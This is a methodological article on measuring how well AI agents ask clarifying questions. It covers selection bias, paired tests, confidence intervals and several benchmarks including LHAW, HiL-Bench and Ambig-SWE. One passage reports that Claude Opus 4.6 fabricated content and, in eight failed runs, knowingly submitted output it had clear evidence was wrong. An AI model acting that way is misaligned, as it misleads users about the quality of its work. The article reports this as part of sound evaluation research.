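The overall gain could still be about right. In fresh runs, GPT-5.2 would also fail some of the 69 requests on which it scored 100%, and the two errors would partly cancel. They would cancel on average if the 100 requests were a random sample of the candidates, but Pu and colleagues picked them by class. Gemini 3 Pro has the same overall bare score, 69%, but a much less extreme split between the classes. GPT-5.2's breakdown is therefore poor evidence that clarification helped only on the outcome-critical requests.

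Results from TheAgentCompany show how much such scores can change in a rerun. The class counts match those from Gemini 3 Flash's runs, so that model apparently produced the labels. By definition, it had solved none of the outcome-critical requests in the labelling runs and had solved each divergent request at least once. When it later ran the released requests without a user, it solved 7% of the outcome-critical requests and 36% of the divergent ones. Using the labelling runs as the score without a user would have raised its apparent gain on outcome-critical requests from 12 points to 19.

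Much of the sorting into these two classes, which was based on Gemini 3 Flash's runs, seems to have been due to chance. The model had solved 54 of the 200 candidates in the two classes at least once. If all 200 had been equally hard, both classes would have scored about 27% in a rerun. The 29-point gap between 7% and 36% suggests a real difference in difficulty, but a much smaller one than the original 100-point gap.

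### Full scores of 100%

Selection can also raise the full score. Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved, so these three models have a full score of 100%. The two models not used for selection scored 87% and 93%.

The SWE-Bench Pro results suggest how far the three scores might fall in a rerun. Those tasks went through the same filter, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Opus, so the three models used for filtering should also have scored 100% on the complete requests. Their published scores on the complete requests are 96% for Sonnet 4.5, 93.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that Pu and colleagues ran these requests again after filtering.

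An inflated full score makes the gap look larger and the share of it recovered (R) look smaller. On MCP-Atlas, Opus has an R of 58% with a full score of 100%. If its full score fell to 88–96%, its R would be 63–76%. Sonnet 4.5 has the highest R of the three models compared earlier, at 67%, but it was the only one whose successes weren't used to select the tasks, so its lead over Opus may come from the filter.

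Gulati and colleagues reran some of the same MCP-Atlas tasks with complete requests, and pass@3 averaged only about 50%. That drop is too large for regression to the mean alone to explain. They used a temperature of zero, limited each reply to 4,096 tokens and included a model that Pu and colleagues hadn't tested, so we can't tell from their scores how much the filter contributed.

### A model that asked no questions

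Gemini 3 Flash never used the simulated user on SWE-Bench Pro, so any change in its score when a user was available can't be due to clarification. Its pass@3 fell from 73% to 72%, but its average share of checkpoints passed rose by 7.0 points, from 43.5% to 50.5%. The other models gained 4.9, 7.5 and 8.1 points on the same measure. Without Gemini 3 Flash for comparison, those gains would appear to come from the simulated user's answers.

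The one-point change in pass@3 combines larger changes in opposite directions. When a user was available, Gemini 3 Flash solved three more divergent requests, but one fewer outcome-critical request and three fewer benign ones. On the twelve requests that lacked context, its pass@3 rose by almost 17 points and its checkpoint score by 19. Someone who broke the results down by type of missing information could easily have presented these gains as a strong effect of clarification.

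Agents can vary this much because a small early difference can change the rest of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same Django issue, both at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led them to search different parts of the code. Only the "Let me check" run fixed the issue. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that started from an identical state.

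Chance probably doesn't explain all of the 7.0-point rise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, single-run scores on 500 software issues had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the variation is similar here, the difference between two averages of three runs on 100 requests should have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and a rise of 7.0 would be about 2.6 times that.

The prompt may explain the rest. When a user was available, Pu and colleagues also told the agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers and that the task might be missing critical information. These warnings could make a model more careful even if it asks nothing. For a model that never asks questions, the free-asking condition measures the combined effect of the prompt and chance.

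### Fresh runs on the same tasks

Discarding the runs used for selection and measuring every condition again corrects for regression to the mean. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how answers change when a company updates its model, kept its screening runs out of the main analysis. It screened 11 benchmarks on three models, with 30 questions from each benchmark and ten runs per question, and chose the benchmarks with enough questions of intermediate difficulty. For GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, repeating the bare condition would take 300 runs for all 100 requests, or 93 for the outcome-critical ones alone.

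Another option is to select the requests using one model's results and score only other models on them. Chance variation in the other models' scores is independent of chance variation in the selecting model's results, so selection doesn't make their scores regress toward the mean. The selecting model shouldn't be included in the comparison unless it also has fresh scores.

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the chosen tasks may still be unusually hard. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) kept families of problems on which Claude Sonnet 5 had failed at least two of three trial items. It then scored models on newly generated problems from those families, and notes that using new problems doesn't undo the selection of families. Likewise, fresh scores on outcome-critical requests in a recovery experiment measure recovery on requests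 chosen to be difficult.

Testing a random sample of unfiltered tasks can show how much filtering affects scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested models on grammatical errors that had already fooled at least two of five models, and the tested models scored close to chance. It also tested 541 more typical sentences and concluded from the comparison that the low scores reflected difficult items, not a general inability to find errors. An evaluator could similarly run all conditions on a random sample of cut requests, including those that the filter would discard.

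The conditions must also cover the same tasks, and the reported percentages can show when some were left out. GPT-5.2's scores on TheAgentCompany, 33.8% without a user and 40.3% with one, fit 26 and 31 successes out of 77, although the table lists 85 requests. Eight requests seem to be missing from both conditions, so the gain is still usable but not directly comparable with the gains of models that completed all 85.

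### Tests for paired results

When every request has one pass or fail in each of two conditions, McNemar's test is a simple way to check whether a gain could be due to chance. It ignores requests with the same result in both conditions. If *b* requests change from failure to success and *c* change from success to failure, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Without a real effect, gains and losses should be about equally common. A value of McNemar's statistic above 3.84 corresponds to a *p*-value below 0.05. With fewer than about 25 changes, it is better to compute the *p*-value exactly, treating each change as a fair coin toss.

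On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 went from 42 solved requests to 74. Pu and colleagues don't report how many changed in each direction, but at worst the model gained all 58 that it had failed and lost 26 that it had solved. McNemar's statistic would then be 32²/84, or 12.2, which gives a *p*-value below 0.001. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

Smaller improvements don't pass this test. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more requests with a user. The class results imply at least nine gains and five losses, and even this most favourable case gives an exact *p*-value of 0.42. GPT-5.2 solved five more requests on TheAgentCompany, where the most favourable case is six gains and one loss, with a *p*-value of 0.125.

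McNemar's test can't detect selection bias. If clarification turned 22 of GPT-5.2's SWE-Bench Pro failures into passes and none of its passes into failures, the *p*-value would be about one in two million. But the calculation assumes that a request whose result changed was equally likely to change in either direction. If requests are labelled outcome-critical because they failed, and the same runs supply the bare score, those requests can only stay the same or improve.

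A published *p*-value can also show that the data weren't properly matched. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size. When each issue is scored only as a pass or a fail, all changes are the same size and the test is practically equivalent to McNemar's. They report a *p*-value of 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for Claude Sonnet 4's gain from Hidden to Interaction, but the model ran on only 100 issues in the Hidden setting. A value that small would require at least 73 of 100 matched issues to change from failure to success and none to change the other way.

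Sonnet 4 would then have solved at most 27% of the issues in Hidden. But it solved about 62% in Interaction, and the largest relative improvement reported for any model is 74%, so its Hidden score must have been at least 35%. The test must therefore have used something other than the 100 matched issues. The gain may be real, but this *p*-value is not good evidence of its strength.

Testing many subgroups creates another risk, since some will look significant by chance. Gulati and colleagues tested five clarification times for each combination of missing information and ambiguity class. They used permutation tests, which shuffle the condition labels thousands of times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. They corrected for the five times within each combination but not for testing 12 combinations, so chance alone could still be expected to produce up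 to 0.6 significant combinations. They found two, so at least one probably reflects a real effect.

### Requests that share a task

McNemar's test treats every request as independent. The 85 cut requests from TheAgentCompany come from only 13 tasks, so an agent that can't navigate the web interface in one task may fail six or seven requests for the same reason. If results for requests from the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 85 requests carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they carry only as much as 13.

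The full scores there are also based on 13 tasks. The best model solved nine and the worst solved seven, so the difference of 15 percentage points between them is only two tasks.

An evaluator can allow for this by resampling the original tasks, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 13 tasks at random from the 13, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, include all its cut requests and its results in every condition.
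3. Compute the gain and R from the combined results.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

Keeping the conditions together when resampling preserves the pairing. With only 13 tasks, the interval tends to be too narrow, and resampling can't correct for tasks that differ from the ones users bring. On MCP-Atlas, each request comes from a different task, so drawing requests is the same as drawing tasks.

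### An interval for the share recovered

Sonnet 4.5's result on MCP-Atlas is the best of these for a worked interval, because its own runs didn't determine which tasks Pu and colleagues kept. Its pass@3 scores were 39% (U), 71% (X) and 87% (F), and its R was 67%. Treating the three scores as independent, the standard error of R is approximately

√(*v*ₓ + R²*v*_F + (1 − R)²*v*_U) / (F − U),

where *v* is a score's sampling variance, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 100 requests, the variances are 0.00206 for X, 0.00113 for F and 0.00238 for U. The square root comes to 0.053, and dividing by the gap of 0.48 gives a standard error of 0.11. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 45% to 88%.

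The result is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 recovered a substantial part of the loss, but not that it recovered two thirds rather than half or four fifths. Pairing the scores by task would require the individual results, but it would probably narrow the interval, because tasks that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the others.

This approximation works poorly when the gap is uncertain. Fieller's method is safer because it doesn't assume that the error in a ratio is symmetrical. Its interval contains every value of R for which (X − U) − R(F − U) is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. For Sonnet 4.5, this interval is 44% to 89%, nearly the same as the approximation gives. In the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, the earliest clarification recovered 95% of the gap for missing goals, but the interval runs from about a third of the gap to more than twice the gap. If the gap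 could be zero, Fieller's method gives an interval with no finite limits.

### How many tasks are needed to compare models

Telling two models apart by R takes far more data than showing that one of them recovers something. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. If both models have a standard error like Sonnet 4.5's and the errors are independent, the number of tasks needed is roughly

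*n* = (4.4/*d*)²,

where *d* is the difference in R. A difference of 20 percentage points requires about 480 tasks, and one of 10 points requires about 1,900. With 100 tasks, the difference would have to be about 44 points. The nine-point difference in R between Opus and Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas is therefore too small to rank them, even without the inflated full score.

Final scores are easier to compare. With a user available, Opus beat Sonnet 4.5 by seven points on MCP-Atlas. If the two models disagree on a quarter of requests, a paired comparison would need about 400 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

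More runs per task also help, although *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks still report a single run with no measure of uncertainty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes nine runs per agent on a fixed set of 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Comparing two gains takes about twice as many runs per condition, because it involves four noisy averages instead of two.

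Those estimates cover only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty about whether another set of tasks would give the same result. More runs on the same tasks can't reduce that uncertainty. LHAW's filter left 222 MCP-Atlas tasks, and by the formula above, an evaluation using all of them would detect only differences in R of at least about 30 points.

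## Measuring models that decide for themselves whether to ask

Users rarely warn a model that their request has a gap in it. The free-asking condition (A) is closest to this situation, but a low score there doesn't show whether the model missed the gap, asked about the wrong thing or failed to use the answer. The transcripts of the free-asking runs can show what happened on a particular request, while the G − A term only compares average scores.

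Suppose three models each attempt 100 requests that nobody could complete without the missing facts, and each succeeds on 30.

| | Asked a question | Received all the missing facts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Model M | 90 | 34 | 30 |
| Model N | 90 | 85 | 30 |

Model L seldom asks. Model M asks often, but mostly not about the missing facts. Model N usually gets those facts but still fails on most of the requests where it does. Its gold score would help explain why. If that score is also about 35%, these tasks are hard for N even when it doesn't have to ask.

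If a model asks mainly on easy requests, its success rate after asking will look too high. A model may also detect a gap but not ask about it. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify failed runs from HiL-Bench. In 20 failures on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it had a tool for asking questions. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. Reading the model's reasoning, where it is available, is the only way to tell whether the model detected the gap.

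### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench is a demanding test of free asking, because its 300 tasks have about 3.8 gaps each and agents almost never pass without asking. These are the pass@3 scores, with recall and precision, which measure how well the agents asked:

| Task and model | Full information | Free asking | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
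| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software repairs** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
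| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Elfeki and colleagues give the best free-asking scores as 38% and 12% in their text, but as 39.3% and 9.4% in their table. Because the bare scores are close to zero, the free-asking score divided by the full score is approximately the share of the gap between bare and full scores that a model recovers. On database queries, Opus 4.6 recovers about 43% of the gap and GPT-5.3-Codex about 6%.

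Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

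The two parts help show where a model goes wrong. On database queries, the two GPT models were about as precise as Opus 4.6, but their main problem was that they asked too little, with only 1.0 and 1.7 questions per task compared with 4.5 for Opus. In one trace, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that relied on a column for economic resilience, even though, according to the documentation, that column didn't exist in the production database. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and resolved nearly as many gaps as Opus, but almost two thirds of its questions didn't address a real gap.

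Ask-F1 is a poor guide to how many tasks a model will solve. It weights precision and recall equally, but only recall measures how many of the answers a task needs were obtained. On database queries, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same Ask-F1 (31% and 32%), yet GLM-5.1 passes 33% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passes 17%. GLM-5.1 resolves 55% of the gaps but asks many questions that resolve none, whereas GPT-5.4 resolves 23% and asks few such questions. On software repairs, Opus 4.6 has the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models in the table and the highest pass rate, although its lead over Gemini is only about six tasks. Ask-F1 is more useful as a summary of how well an agent uses its user's attention, and a report should always give precision and recall beside it.

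Elfeki and colleagues also used a reward based on these two quantities to train Qwen3 32B, and its Ask-F1 on new database tasks rose from 18% to 46%. Both precision and recall improved, and the model passed more tasks, so training can reduce such models' reluctance to ask. But once developers train on a measure like this, a high score on it becomes weaker evidence that users will benefit, so evaluators need to check task success separately.

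HiL-Bench can't isolate failures to use an answer, because its full condition doesn't test what the agent does with an answer that arrives partway through a task. Counting how often agents succeed at a task after obtaining all the answers for it would isolate these failures.

### Why each extra gap matters so much

An agent needs the answer to every gap to pass a HiL-Bench task, so its chance of passing falls steeply as the number of gaps grows. If it has a chance *r* of resolving each of *k* independent gaps, its chance of resolving them all is *r* to the power of *k*.

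| Chance of resolving each gap | 1 gap | 2 gaps | 3 gaps | 4 gaps | 5 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |

Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in database tasks, which have about four each. If gaps and runs were independent, it would resolve every gap in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs on 36% of tasks. Its actual pass@3 was close to that, at 39.3%. Imperfect recall is therefore enough to explain why a model that finds most of the gaps can still get a very low score.

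The formula doesn't work for GPT-5.4. With a recall of 22.7%, the model should resolve all four gaps on fewer than 1% of tasks, even with three runs, but it passed 17.3% of tasks. The gaps can't have been independent for this model. It probably questioned the user thoroughly on a few tasks and hardly at all on the rest, and it may have filled some gaps by guessing correctly.

Comparing free-asking scores from different benchmarks therefore requires knowing how many gaps their tasks have. Requests in LHAW lack one or two pieces of information, so an agent with the same habits would score much higher there. Success rates also exaggerate differences in skill when tasks have several gaps. With four gaps, an agent that improves its recall from 60% to 80% roughly triples its chance of getting every answer. Recall per gap is a steadier way to compare agents, while the success rate reflects what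 the user receives.

### Noticing that something is missing

Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent asks questions when a request is complete. In Ambig-SWE's detection test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the original software issue or the vague summary, and recorded whether the agents asked the user anything.

They repeated the test with three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing details and skip questions only if it was sure it had everything. The strong prompt said that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter. Each cell gives the share of vague issues on which the agent failed to ask, then the share of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

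| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The two numbers are informative only together. With the strong prompt, Llama missed only 6% of the vague issues, the lowest rate in the table, because it asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the complete issues. With the neutral prompt, it asked slightly more often about complete issues (46%) than about vague ones (43%), so it showed no sign of telling them apart. Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt asked about 82% of the vague issues and 3% of the complete ones, a difference of 79 points.

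The prompt can matter as much as the model. Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the vague issues with the neutral prompt but 9% with the moderate one, while encouragement made Deepseek-v2 ask less. A benchmark that uses one prompt may therefore rank models by how they react to that prompt's wording. Testing each model with two or three prompts is enough to reveal this.

The test counted questions only in the first three turns, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. This may be unfair to agents that explore the code before asking. The Claude Sonnet models did this in the experiment that required questions, and then asked only about what they couldn't find. An agent that explored for four turns before asking would be counted as not noticing that information was missing. The summaries are also far vaguer than most real issues, so the rates for the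 models that did well are probably higher than they would be on real issues.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured the questions separately, by how much the user's replies changed a numerical representation of what the agent knew. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount of information (0.136 and 0.135), yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of issues and Haiku 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that models differ in how well they integrate answers. A simpler explanation is that Sonnet is better at repairing software, since each model reached about 80% of the score it got when given the full issue from the start. A model that fails to use answers would score low compared with its own full-issue score, so that is a better test than comparing it with another model.

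### Stopping too early

An agent can ask a good question about one missing fact and still start work too soon, while a second is still missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* using MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Most of the problems consist of variables linked by fixed rules, so a program can work out which values the model needs and whether it has enough to determine the answer.

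For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always identifies it, but any two of these facts can leave more than one possibility. The problem therefore has a *k* of 3, where *k* is the smallest number of facts guaranteed to settle the answer. With luck, a model might need fewer, since an animal with gills must be the shark.

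When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts were missing from logic problems, the models rarely answered that none were. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They were worse at picking out which facts were missing. No model picked the right two in more than 40% of the problems missing two facts, or the right three in more than 20% of the problems missing three. Telling the models how many to pick helped only a little. In conversation, they often stopped asking before they had enough information.

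A poor first question mattered much less. On logic problems missing two or three facts, most models got enough information about as often when only their second question was useful as when their first was. Models that took more turns tended to get enough information more often, especially on the harder problems. The correlation across models rose from 0.19 when one fact was missing to 0.66 on the problems missing the most. An evaluator who scores only the first question would not see whether a model keeps asking.

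Huang and colleagues score the information separately from the answer. They call a conversation sufficient if the facts the model obtained determine the right answer, whatever the model then replies. Combining the two scores gives four outcomes:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough information** | Recovery | The model failed to use what it had |
| **Too little information** | A guess that worked | The model stopped early or asked the wrong things |

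Models can often guess correctly without asking. On MediQ, an older benchmark of medical questions, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters got 58–69% right from the incomplete description alone, compared with 86–91% from the full one. Huang and colleagues limit the effect of guessing by running the same problem once with each possible answer as the hidden one, so a model that always picks the most likely answer can't get every version right.

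They also isolated failures to use information by giving several models the same transcripts of finished Twenty Questions games and having each model name the hidden object. Stronger models were right more often. The equivalent for agents would be to stop a run just after the user's last reply and have several models continue from there.

These problems are more structured than most real tasks. In four of the five domains the model picks its questions from a list, and every question counts the same. But evaluators can apply the same sufficiency check to requests they have removed details from, because they have a record of what they removed. They only need to check whether every removed value appears in the user's replies.

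### Searching instead of asking

An agent with a search tool has another way to avoid asking. If a question about a novel fits three books by the same author, more searching will turn up more about all three, but it can't reveal which one the user meant. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench around this situation. It has 211 web-search questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps to answer, and 463 of the steps contain an ambiguity or a factual mistake. A simulated user supplies a clue when the agent asks about one. These are results for four of the eleven models, without any warning about ambiguity:

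| Model | Correct final answers | Detection F1 | Accurate questions | Questions that led to progress | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 61.9% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 48.9% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 39.6% | 78.6% | 60.7% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 16.0% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 0.07 |

The tasks have 2.2 flawed steps on average, so even the best model asked about fewer than half of them. Qwen3.6-Max and MiniMax-M2.7 have similar final scores for different reasons. Qwen's questions were as good as any other model's, but it asked fewer than twenty in the whole benchmark. MiniMax asked slightly more often than Opus 4.7, but four in ten of its questions were unproductive.

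A prompt that warned the agents about ambiguity raised their average detection F1 from 45.3% to 64.9%, but raised correct answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Opus 4.7's detection improved by 20 points and it asked nearly twice as many questions, yet its final score went from 39.8% to 38.9%. It completed more of the intermediate steps (61.6%, up from 57.0%), but a long task needs all of them, so better detection at some steps can leave the final score unchanged.

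Tao and colleagues found that agents that kept searching at an ambiguous step often did worse than agents that guessed. However, agents probably search longest at the hardest steps, where success rates would be low whatever they did. A fairer test would stop some searches early, at random, and make the agent either guess or ask. For an evaluator reading transcripts, repeated searches that return the same candidates are still a useful sign that the agent hasn't recognised that it is missing information.

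### Coding skill and question quality

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that program well are also good at noticing missing details. If they were, ordinary coding benchmarks would be enough. The test uses 419 programming problems from which two annotators deleted one to three necessary details. For example, one problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B². At each turn, the model must either ask one question or submit its code, with no limit on the number of questions.

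Fang and colleagues tested six models and conclude that models that are good at generating code aren't reliably good at clarification. Letting models reason for longer improved their code but barely improved their ability to find the ambiguities, and clarification got much worse as the number of ambiguities rose. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but a result in Ambig-SWE is consistent with this conclusion. Qwen 3 Coder repairs software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when given complete issues, but it never asked a question in the detection test.

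ClarifyCodeBench also has bare, gold and full conditions. Every model did much worse on the cut problems than on the complete ones, and recovered some of the loss by asking questions. The models did better still when given the prepared questions and answers, scoring only slightly below their results on the complete problems. This suggests that when models asked their own questions, they fell short mostly because they didn't get information they could have used.

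Fang and colleagues score the questions in two ways. Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR) gives credit for each question that targets a deleted detail, with less credit for later turns. If *hᵢ* is 1 when the question in turn *i* targets a new detail and 0 otherwise, the credit is

Σ *hᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1),

and TKQR divides it by the most that a model could have earned. The printed formula computes that maximum over the number of turns the model took or the number of deleted details, whichever is smaller. A model that asks one good question about a problem with three gaps and then stops therefore gets a perfect TKQR of 1, although it lacks two of the three answers.

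Optimal Round Adherence (ORA) is meant to detect this. It equals 1 when the model takes one round for each deleted detail plus one to submit its code, and it falls to 0.5 when the number of rounds is off by half. If submitting counts as a round, the model that stopped after one question took two rounds instead of the ideal four, so its ORA is 0.5. But ORA doesn't measure whether the questions were useful, so a model that asked three useless questions before submitting would score 1. The two figures should be reported together, and plain recall would be easier to interpret than either.

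### The cost of a question

An agent could find every gap in a request by asking about everything, but its user would soon stop answering. Pu and colleagues tested whether agents adjust to the user's patience. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of LHAW's 100 MCP-Atlas requests and varied the prompt's description of the user. The patient "supervisor" was in a live session, waiting to answer. The "standard" user was doing other work but available. The "busy executive" was not to be disturbed unless guessing would lead to a factual failure.

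| User | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints passed | Published gain per question | Gain per question within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 | 29 points |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 | 30 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 | 38 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 | 40 points |

Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as many questions when it believed the user was busy, and it lost about a third of the gain. It also asked selectively, averaging 0.99 questions per run when the user was patient and the missing information was essential, but 0.22 when the user was busy and the agent could manage without it.

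The published gain per question is the average gain divided by the total number of questions the model asked across all runs, so it depends on the number of runs. For the prompt with no description, 23.3 divided by 186 is 0.125, published as 0.13. If Pu and colleagues had run each request six times instead of three, Sonnet would have asked about 372 questions, the average gain would have stayed at about 23 points, and the gain per question would have fallen to 0.06. The figure can be used to rank models that made the same number of runs on the same requests, but it can't be compared with figures from another study, or even with LHAW's own results on TheAgentCompany, which come from 255 runs.

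Dividing the gain by the number of questions per run avoids this. With no description of the user, Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs, or 0.62 per run, and gained 23.3 points. If the whole gain came from the answers, each question raised the share of checkpoints passed in its run by an average of about 38 points (23.3/0.62).

Even this average can mislead someone choosing between two settings, because the extra questions usually help less than the earlier ones. The patient user answered 142 more questions than the busy user, and the gain was 8.9 points higher. That is about 19 points per extra question, less than half the busy user's average of 40. Suppose a finished task saves someone 30 minutes, partial progress saves a proportionate amount, and each interruption takes 10 minutes. Questions to the busy user would save about 12 minutes each and be worth asking, but the extra questions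 to the patient user would save less than 6 minutes each, too little to justify the interruption.

Better questions can also reduce the cost. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write clarifying questions about software issues. A simulated user answered them, and a separate coding agent then attempted the repair. These are the results on 250 issues with information removed:

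| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 69% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | 100% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three issues, so the two are level, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. For both models, the original issue contained an answer to only about 37% of the questions, so CLARITI didn't need fewer because it asked things users were more likely to know. The models differed more clearly in what they asked about, with 26% of CLARITI's questions concerning error messages and other signs of the failure, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In a separate analysis of 700 cut issues, this kind of information was the most closely linked to success, although the ranking was uncertain.

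The training rewarded questions that users could answer. Without that reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, and Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the coding agent. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. The version without the reward still did slightly better than asking no questions, and an early version of CLARITI solved only 24.2% of issues, even though a higher share of its questions were answerable than in the final version. That early version asked 1.5 questions per issue, so it may not have asked for enough information.

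CLARITI wrote its questions before the agent started work, and every issue was missing information. The experiment is therefore closer to a test where the model must ask than to one where it decides whether to ask. It shows how to ask fewer questions about unclear requests, but not how to avoid asking when a request is already clear.

### When most requests are clear

Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose complete and vague issues with equal probability in their detection test. If most of a model's users write clear requests, even a low rate of needless questions can produce many interruptions. Let *p* be the share of requests that are unclear, *m* the share of unclear requests on which the model fails to ask, and *n* the share of clear requests on which it asks. The share of its interruptions that are needed is

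*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*n*].

Suppose 20% of requests are unclear. Applying the error rates from Ambig-SWE to 1,000 requests, of which 200 are unclear, gives:

| Model and prompt | Needed interruptions | Needless interruptions | Gaps missed | Share of interruptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 112 | 64 | 88 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 164 | 24 | 36 | 87% |
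| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 86 | 368 | 114 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 188 | 744 | 12 | 20% |

About four in five of Llama's questions are unnecessary with either prompt. A model that asked at random would do equally well, because 20% of requests are unclear. With the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 asks one user in five for clarification, usually when the request is unclear. If only 5% of requests were unclear, the share of its questions that were needed would drop to 59%, even if it behaved the same way.

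The result is sensitive to small errors in *n*, the rate of needless questions. Sonnet 4's rate was 8%, 10% and 3% with the three prompts. If the true rate with the strong prompt were 6% instead of 3%, the needed share would fall from 87% to 77%. A test for everyday use therefore needs many clear requests, not just a few added as a check.

The share of unclear requests can also change which prompt looks best. On Ambig-SWE, where half the requests are unclear, Sonnet 3.5 made the right choice 60% of the time with the neutral prompt and 84% with the moderate one. If only 20% of requests were unclear, it would be right 84% of the time with the neutral prompt and 79% with the moderate one, because with the neutral prompt it never asks about a clear request. The moderate prompt does better once more than a quarter of requests are unclear.

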